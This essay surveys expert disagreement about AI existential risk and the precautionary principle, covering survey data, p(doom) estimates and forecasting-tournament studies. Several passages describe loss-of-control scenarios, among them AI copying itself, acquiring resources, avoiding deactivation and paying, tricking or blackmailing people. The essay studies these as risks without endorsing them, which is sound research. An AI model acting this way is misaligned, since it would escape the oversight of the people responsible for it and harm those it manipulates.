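# Expert Disagreement about AI Catastrophe as Grounds for or against Precaution

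## What the precautionary principle asks for, and where expert disagreement enters

The precautionary principle is a rule of environmental and health policy that bars governments from putting off measures against a serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is not fully certain. The principle emerged in German law in the 1970s, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), and states have since written it into several environmental treaties. Lawyers and scientists now argue about whether it should also govern artificial intelligence (AI), a technology that some researchers think could end human civilisation and others think poses no such danger.

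Both sides of that argument start from the lack of scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, conclude that "the absence of scientific certainty cannot justify regulatory inaction". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that a liberal state should not restrict anyone's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". What the precautionary principle requires helps explain how they can reach opposite conclusions from the same fact.

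### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro that June. In its first sentence, states undertake to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Under the second sentence, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ...".

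Principle 15 is a modest requirement because it rules out only one reason for not acting, which is that the science is still incomplete. A minister does not breach it by refusing to act because the measure costs too much, or because the damage would be slight and easy to repair.

*Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives asbestos as an example of regulators using lack of proof as an excuse for inaction. Authorities disregarded the possibility that asbestos caused lung disease while nobody had proved the link, and by the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

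Principle 15 concerns only the environment. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extends the rule to human, animal and plant health. Lawyers dispute how much further it reaches. Druzin and colleagues, who want it to cover AI, acknowledge that a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel in 2006 found no authoritative international judgment recognising it as a general principle of law.

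### Harm, trigger and remedy

Philosophers who have compared the many versions of the principle find much the same structure in all of them: if an activity may cause harm of a certain severity, and the evidence for that harm reaches a certain level, somebody should take a certain kind of measure. The versions differ in how they specify the harm, the level of evidence and the measure.

The Rio Declaration's version of the principle covers threats of "serious or irreversible" damage. Irreversibility matters in its own right because governments normally improve policy by learning from their mistakes, and they cannot do that when the first mistake is permanent.

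The level of evidence, or evidential trigger, is the minimum support a suspected harm needs before the precautionary principle applies to it. The drafters at Rio made it clear that the evidence can fall short of full certainty, but they did not state how far short. Some minimum is necessary because a person with enough imagination can connect almost any activity to a catastrophe, and a government that took precautions against every such story would also have to take them against its own precautions. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, interpretations of the principle vary mainly on how much scientific uncertainty can still prompt the authorities to act.

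The European Commission tried to set a minimum standard of evidence for invoking the precautionary principle. Officials must first identify the potentially dangerous effects, and scientists must then evaluate the available data as completely as they can. The principle applies if that evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Officials do not need proof of cause and effect or a numerical probability, but they need more than a suspicion, since the Commission rules out using the principle to justify arbitrary decisions.

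According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik proposed a different floor. He held that a threat must be plausible, meaning that there are scientific arguments for it, such as its coherence with what is already known or a precedent in a similar case. Plausibility in this sense is separate from probability, so a person can find a threat plausible and still think it almost impossible. On Resnik's account, a very low estimate of the risk therefore does not by itself show that the trigger has not been met, though on other accounts it might.

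The remedy must be proportionate, meaning that the burden it imposes must fit the seriousness and plausibility of the harm. The European Commission lists options much milder than prohibition, including a research programme or a public warning, and accepts that a decision to do nothing can be legitimate. A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases but the only possible response in others. Measures are also provisional, and authorities should review them as the science develops.

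Even when everyone agrees that the trigger has been met, the choice of remedy can stay open. An example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, shows why. A lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands the reason. Officials can add iron acetate to the water or do nothing. Scientists hold three opinions:

1. The iron acetate will save the lake, which will otherwise die.
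2. The lake will recover in any case.
3. The lake will die in any case.

They all accept that the iron acetate will harm land animals that drink from the lake, though less seriously than the loss of the lake would. Put the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, and the outcomes are these:

| | If opinion 1 is right | If opinion 2 is right | If opinion 3 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
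| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

One candidate for a precautionary rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The worst outcome of adding iron acetate is −17 and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Another candidate is minimax regret, which means working out how far each option falls short of the best available one under each opinion, then choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adding iron acetate falls short by 0, 5 and 5, and doing nothing by 7, 0 and 0, so minimax regret favours adding the iron acetate. Hansson thinks maximin is the truly precautionary rule, while other scholars defend minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Since the two rules recommend opposite actions for the same scientists, opinions and values, expert disagreement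 may be a reason to take precautions, but it does not determine which precaution a government should take.

### Weak and strong versions

Principle 15 is the standard example of a weak version, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delay. The standard strong version comes from a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters, where 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a statement. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, gives the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

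The Wingspread group dropped Rio's requirement that the harm be serious or irreversible, so their rule covers any threat of harm to health or the environment. They also dropped the words "cost-effective". Under their rule, precautionary measures "should be taken", whereas governments at Rio had only promised not to use uncertainty as a reason for postponing them. The rule also puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity", so a company has to show that its product is safe before the public has to show that it is dangerous.

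Some European law already works this way. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before anyone may sell them, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of European Union policy, consumers must demonstrate the danger of most other products. Under the precautionary principle, authorities may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case.

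The effect of a dispute among experts depends on the version of the principle. Under a weak version, a government cannot cite the dispute as its reason for waiting, but it may have other reasons, and the dispute does not oblige it to take any particular action. Under a strong version, a developer must demonstrate safety, which is hard while credible specialists maintain that the product is dangerous, so a lasting dispute could keep the product off the market indefinitely. Critics of "the precautionary principle" often have the strong version in mind, while its defenders often mean the weak one.

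### Scientific uncertainty and expert disagreement

So far, "the science is unsettled" has covered two different things. One is scientific uncertainty, where the evidence does not settle whether a harm will occur or how probable it is. The other is expert disagreement, where qualified people give different answers to the same question. Principle 15 mentions only certainty, not consensus.

Expert disagreement and scientific uncertainty often go together, and officials have treated the first as a sign of the second. The European Commission counts controversy over existing data among the sources of scientific uncertainty. It also cites a ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body, in a dispute over growth hormones in meat, that divergent views among qualified scientists who have studied a question "may indicate a state of scientific uncertainty". The Appellate Body limited this claim to some cases.

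Extending Hansson's lake example shows that uncertainty can exist without disagreement. Suppose the three groups of scientists meet, compare their measurements and agree that they cannot tell from the data which of the three opinions is right. Each group gives up its confident forecast, and they all now agree that nobody knows. The uncertainty is as great as it was before, and the officials face the same decision.

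Tobacco is the familiar case of disagreement without much uncertainty. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 because they feared that scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became the industry's refrain. Some of the doubters were eminent, including Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, who argued in the late 1950s that a shared genetic cause might explain both smoking and lung cancer. Anyone who judged the evidence by whether qualified people dissented would have thought the question far more open than it was.

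Agreement can also lag behind evidence when nobody is deliberately spreading doubt. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, and Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, estimates that something like a scientific consensus took about eighty more years to form. Cotra attributes much of the delay to science as an institution, because scientists admit only certain kinds of evidence, for good reasons, and so reach shared conclusions more slowly than a well-informed individual might. However, this example was chosen with hindsight, and many lone forecasts from the 1890s turned out to be wrong.

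The European Commission says officials should take due account of a view that only a minority of scientists hold, provided that others recognise the minority's credibility and reputation. European policy therefore does not require scientific consensus to trigger precaution. But the proviso is hard to apply in a bitter dispute, because people also disagree about whether the minority is credible.

### Two readings of the disagreement about AI

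The central harm in the AI debate is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Few people doubt that an outcome so hard to reverse would be serious enough for Principle 15 if it happened. The disagreement is over whether the threat is credible enough to trigger the principle.

People in that quarrel often state their views as a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term began as slang among people who work on AI safety. It is easy to read too much into a p(doom), which is only a report of someone's opinion. If one researcher answers 1% and another answers 20%, they disagree, but the figures do not show how much evidence supports either answer. Ten researchers might all answer 5% and say they were guessing, in which case they would agree but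 the uncertainty would be very large.

On one reading, expert disagreement is a sign that the trigger has been met. Qualified people have examined the question and cannot settle it, so full scientific certainty is lacking, and enough of them take the danger seriously to make it more than speculation. Governments wrote Principle 15 for this situation. They agreed at Rio not to use a lack of full certainty as a reason for delay, and waiting for consensus would break that commitment.

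On the other reading, the same disagreement suggests that the trigger has not been met. The principle requires some positive evidence that the harm could occur, beyond a lack of proof that it will not. If that evidence existed, informed people who examined it would at least agree that the threat is real. Since they do not, the threat is conjecture, and a government that imposes costly restrictions based on conjecture is acting arbitrarily.

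Each reading fails in some cases outside AI. If governments had treated dissent as a sign that the trigger was not met, a cigarette company could have delayed regulation for as long as it could find a respectable scientist to disagree. If dissent is enough to meet the trigger, a few people with good credentials can invoke the principle against any harm they choose. Which mistake is the greater danger with AI depends on how widely experts disagree and why.

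## Surveys of AI researchers: how widely their risk estimates differ

The main evidence on how widely AI researchers disagree comes from surveys. The newest large one is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted the replies into categories. Only about 3% of the replies fell under existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 11%, just ahead of misuse and misinformation. 87% of the researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

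In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, takes the results to suggest that they are not. The results don't support that conclusion, because the question was only about people's greatest worry. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% may still worry more about fake news, which is already here. Another 4% of replies were about alignment and control (whether AI systems will share human aims and stay under human direction), which overlaps with existential risk.

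O'Donovan and colleagues also collected the answers some time before publication, in June and July 2024. As Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out, this was before the arrival of reasoning models (systems that work through a problem in steps before answering).

The largest published set of probability estimates dates from October 2023. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers about catastrophe since 2016. The group ran a new wave in 2024, but its *FAQ*, posted after October 2025, still listed the results as "coming soon". The researchers in the 2023 survey answered a few months after the release of GPT-4, and their views may have changed a good deal since.

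### Four questions about catastrophe

For that survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 18,500 invitations reached a working address, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The peer-reviewed version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out under the same title in October 2025 with more detail on who had responded.

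Respondents first had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist one day. They then divided 100% of probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst outcome. Later, each respondent got one of three direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

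| What respondents estimated | Answers | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

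The people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher estimates than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general. The first cannot be more probable than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one of the direct questions, but random groups of this size should have given closer estimates. Psychologists have long known that people can judge a specific story more likely than the broader event that contains it, and that may have happened here.

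The question's format also affected the estimates. People gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9% when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, but gave extinction or disempowerment a mean of 16.2% when they estimated it on its own, even though "extremely bad" is at least as broad a category.

### Why "5%" and "14%" can describe the same answers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, reports that researchers estimate a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years. The median of the same 655 survey answers is 5%, which another writer could report just as accurately. The question also covered disempowerment, so neither figure is for extinction alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites a third figure from the survey, the 38% of respondents who gave extremely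 bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

Suppose nine researchers give estimates of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 70%. The median is the middle estimate, 5%, and the mean is 16%. If the most pessimistic researcher lowered their estimate from 70% to 25%, the mean would fall to 11%, but the median would still be 5%.

The real answers have a similar shape, with most of them low and a long tail of high ones. On the question about future AI advances, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Since the median was 5%, the upper quartile must lie between 19% and 24%. So about a quarter of the researchers put the risk at roughly 20% or higher, while at least half put it at 5% or lower. The choice between the mean, the median and other pooling rules can change the headline figure threefold, though which one a government should use is a separate question.

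Researchers disagree with one another about AI risk, but many are also uncertain themselves. Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Respondents also agreed more about prioritizing AI safety research than about the size of the risk. About 70% wanted society to give this research a higher priority, a mild precaution of the kind the European Commission lists. They split on slowing AI progress, a stronger precaution. Asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current speed.

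### Plausible or probable

In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed that it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 64% disagreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part.

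The question was whether such a catastrophe is plausible, so the result does not mean that 36% expected one, or that the average researcher put its probability at 36%. The event also differs from those in the AI Impacts survey. A nuclear-scale disaster could leave most of humanity alive, and it could come from an automated weapon that worked as its designers intended, with no loss of control.

Still, sceptics can fairly cite the finding that nearly two-thirds of these researchers did not find the threat plausible, because the question is closer to Resnik's version of the evidential trigger than any request for a probability is. But Resnik asked only for scientific arguments in a threat's favour, while the respondents may have taken "plausible" to mean "reasonably likely". The other survey gives some reason to suspect this, since 58% of its respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least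 a 5% chance. The comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys had different samples, dates and time limits.

### Who answered

The obvious weakness of the AI Impacts survey is that 85% of the invited researchers did not respond. Among those who did, 58% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. The share of all invited researchers who held that view could be as low as about 9%, if every nonrespondent would have given a lower estimate, or as high as about 94%, if none would have. Neither extreme is believable, but the range shows how much depends on whether respondents resemble nonrespondents.

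There is decent evidence that people's views on extinction had little effect on who completed the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, so people could not easily choose to take part because of those views. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, which suggests that few quit because the questions annoyed them.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Mitchell, an AI researcher who ignored the invitation, says she suspects that junior people would be more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues confirmed this when they compared samples of responders and non-responders and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at only 69% of the base rate. But these researchers held much the same views as everyone else, and 59% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.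 The figure was 48% among people with 20 or more years in their field. A more senior sample might have been somewhat less worried, but it would still have been divided.

People who already fear AI may also have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts accepts that this is probably true of safety researchers, so it looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so a committed minority cannot have produced the headline figure. The median among respondents who had thought about the subject a lot was 9%. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) addresses this question.

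O'Donovan and colleagues had a larger sample but a lower response rate. They report a rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of the 99,516 they invited. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

### What people mean by 5%

Respondents favor round numbers, so a small change in their answers can move the median a lot. The share answering 10% or more was 47% when the question was about AI advances and 51% when it was about losing control. That four-point difference doubled the median from 5% to 10%, because hardly anyone chose a number in between.

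A more serious worry is that people who are not used to tiny probabilities write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of other participants, who answered in the usual way.

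AI Impacts replies that a researcher who thought the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. It also points to the many answers of 10% and above, which are hard to explain as clumsy attempts to report a tiny risk. These are good arguments against the view that the true median is close to zero, but they do not show that respondents could tell a 5% risk from a 2% risk, which few people can do.

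It is also unclear whether researchers would stand by their numbers outside a survey. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an online essay, calls the public attitude of machine learning researchers "wildly out of step" with the claim that half of them see at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. A commenter objects that the essay treats quick survey answers as settled beliefs. If the commenter is right, the surveys record the numbers researchers give when asked, which may differ from what they would conclude after studying the question.

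O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for predictions at all, because they think it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides the diversity and uncertainty in the field. The objection is fair to a single headline figure but less so to the full set of answers, which shows the diversity quite well.

### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

AI researchers know how to build AI systems but may not know how those systems will affect society. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, and some of the answers support this. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but gave full automation of every occupation a 50% chance only by 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

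Some of their forecasts can already be checked. In 2023 the respondents thought it would take 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics without human help, but it took about three. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts on AI's progress in mathematics. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites the collection alongside a *Le Monde* article whose headline includes the complaint "They have annihilated my field of research".

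The respondents' bad forecast about mathematics is a reason to distrust the precision of their answers on harder subjects. It does not make their risk estimates wrong. They estimated the chance of extremely bad outcomes on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so those estimates did not depend on getting the date right.

Other forecasters have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a group made up largely of junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate, so worrying about AI evidently did not prevent them from predicting its progress. But predicting test scores a year ahead is only weak evidence of good judgment about human extinction.

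### Lists of famous people's estimates

Journalists and campaigners often quote individual p(doom) figures instead of surveys, and Wikipedia keeps a list of these figures. Hinton's estimate below comes from *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which cites the Wikipedia list. Bengio's and Amodei's come from the treaty proposal, and Irving's and Williams's come from Klainerman.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Time limit or condition reported |
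|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 50% | Human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI | None |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | None |
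| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

These people are answering different questions. Williams's figure looks the most alarming, but it assumes that governments and companies do nothing. Someone who shared that view but saw only a 10% chance of inaction, and no risk otherwise, would put the overall risk at 7%.

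Even if the questions matched, a list of individual estimates would be weaker evidence than a survey because the people on it aren't a sample from a defined group. It includes people who are well known and willing to state a number, and there is no way to count those who declined or were never asked. A list can show that opinions run from nearly zero to near certainty, but not whether the typical researcher is close to either end.

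Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Self-selection is not the only possible explanation, since the audience answered more than two years after the researchers and chose from ranges, but people who attend an event about AI and extinction are not a random sample.

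Named estimates have one advantage over anonymous ones, since anyone can ask Hinton or Bengio to defend their figures. Lists of named estimates are therefore more useful for finding arguments than for measuring opinion.

### What the spread of answers says about the science

Grace and colleagues argue that the experts' answers would not differ this much if there were strong evidence, understood by all of them, that catastrophe was certain or that it was implausible. The survey also disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. AI Impacts gives that claim as a main reason for asking researchers about the risk.

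The spread of estimates does not show why researchers disagree. They might differ because the evidence is thin, because they have seen different evidence, because they read the question differently or because they are guessing. Any of these could produce the same mean, median and quartiles. A wide spread does not prove that the evidence is weak either, since some experts may not have looked at it. The European Commission's test for precaution calls for scientists to evaluate the data, and a poll of their opinions cannot replace that evaluation.

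ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers brought forward their date for high-level machine intelligence by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. But their answers about extinction from AI advances barely moved. The mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%, the median stayed at 5%, and the middle half of the answers still spanned 19 percentage points. Only 149 people had answered that question in 2022, though, and on the broader question about extremely bad outcomes the mean fell from 14% to 9%. So a year of striking progress changed what researchers expected AI to be able to do, without bringing them closer together on whether it would be catastrophic. Somebody would have to ask for their reasons to find out why. Their estimates may depend on questions that better chatbots do not help answer, such as how hard it will be to control much more capable systems, or many of them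 may have been guessing both times.

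## Studies of why the experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, has twice tried to find out why experts disagree by having people with very different estimates of AI risk argue with each other. Severin Field instead asked AI researchers what they believed about advanced AI and how much they knew about AI safety research.

### A tournament that paid people to be persuasive

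The Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI or on another possible threat to humanity, such as nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what the others would forecast.

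After months of discussion, the median estimates were still far apart. The experts in the first two rows are AI specialists, and those in the last two come from all the fields:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe on that scale from any cause | 20% | 9% |
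| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the threat from AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the organisers, argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed each clue and adjusted their estimates. It makes more sense if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will ever prove them wrong. The organisers point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Someone who sincerely thinks the danger will come late would also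 forecast this way. That belief less easily explains why the most worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Facts about AI cannot explain this pattern, because they have no bearing on how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone. Some participants seem to have thought the world was more fragile in general than others did.

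The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members often regard AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). A commenter on the Institute's announcement suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more inclined to believe in AI catastrophe.

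There was also less debate than four months suggests. One participant remembers waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning was forgotten. Another had wanted calls because written comments did not suit such a complicated subject. The two sides may therefore have failed to agree because they had never properly engaged with each other.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

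In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and far more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where they differ and what evidence would change their minds. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

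The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, whom they expected to answer above 10%. They began their search for these people with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

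Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no world economy, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

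The researchers chose people for their opposite views, so the gap between these groups doesn't measure how widely experts in general disagree. The project does show that eight weeks of argument changed very little. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a change unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

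Lack of effort does not explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views. At the end, both sides could list their opponents' best arguments much as the opponents themselves did. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, the disagreement survived these exchanges, so ignorance of the opposing case is unlikely to be its main cause.

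This sort of stubbornness is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such projects had changed their beliefs or their opponents'. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could often run an experiment together and argue about the result, whereas the participants in the AI project had no experiment that would tell them what happens by 2100.

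Several sceptics found their own estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The median sceptic put the chance of that event at 1%, while the median concerned participant put it at 32%. People can disagree widely about the probability and still agree about what to do.

### What would change their minds by 2030

Much of the project was a search for cruxes, defined as questions whose answers would, on average, most change a group's estimate of the risk. The answers might bring the two sides closer together or drive them further apart. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the long-run risk if it happened.

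The crux most likely to narrow the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

The forecasts of two participants, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, show how much a METR report on these abilities would narrow the disagreement. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR reported the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would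 report the abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. Using a compromise probability of 22% for that outcome, the gap should shrink by about one point on average, or roughly 5%.

The gap shrinks only because of the compromise. On Yael's own forecasts, the possible rise and fall cancel out. This must be true for any consistent person, because someone who expects to be less worried later has reason to be less worried now. The gap narrows on average only if Blake is at least partly right that METR will probably find nothing.

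The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a positive report, but thought there was only a 1% chance of one. Most of the expected convergence came from the concerned group, who would lower their estimates if no such report appeared by 2030.

The table gives the results for this crux and several other questions. Each pair of figures gives the concerned median first and the sceptical median second. The last column shows the effect on disagreement for the median pair of opponents.

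| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 5% smaller |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient in some major field within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 0.3% | 1% smaller |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | 2% larger |
| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 0.1% | 2% larger |
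| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.1% | 10% larger |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25%, 10% | 25%, 0.1% | No real change |

Some of these questions would drive the groups further apart because only one group cares about the answer. If the alignment researchers did not become less worried, the concerned participants would raise their estimates, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question would not change theirs either way. Each group said that the most informative event before 2030 would be a change of mind among people who currently shared its view.

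Later events bear most clearly on the mathematics question. AI has since solved long-standing open problems, far sooner than most researchers expected, but in 2023 neither group thought such a success would be strong evidence about catastrophe. Their forecasts implied that spectacular progress would probably not bring the experts together.

The 5% figure for the METR question covers that question alone. All the evidence before 2030 could close more of the gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several surprises together. The sceptics' low starting point also limited the effect any question could have. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

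People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. The researchers asked twice about a pair of AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The second figure is lower than their estimate without any disasters. Presumably some of them had begun to consider how governments would respond. With eleven people in each group and answers this unstable, the ranking of most cruxes is unreliable, though the METR question stayed near the top for the concerned group when the researchers allowed for chance.

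### The same danger in different centuries

Both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people now have over other species. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

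The sceptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought that some important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that humanity would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The concerned participants replied that an AI system could act in the physical world by paying, tricking or blackmailing people, and that AI would speed up its own development.

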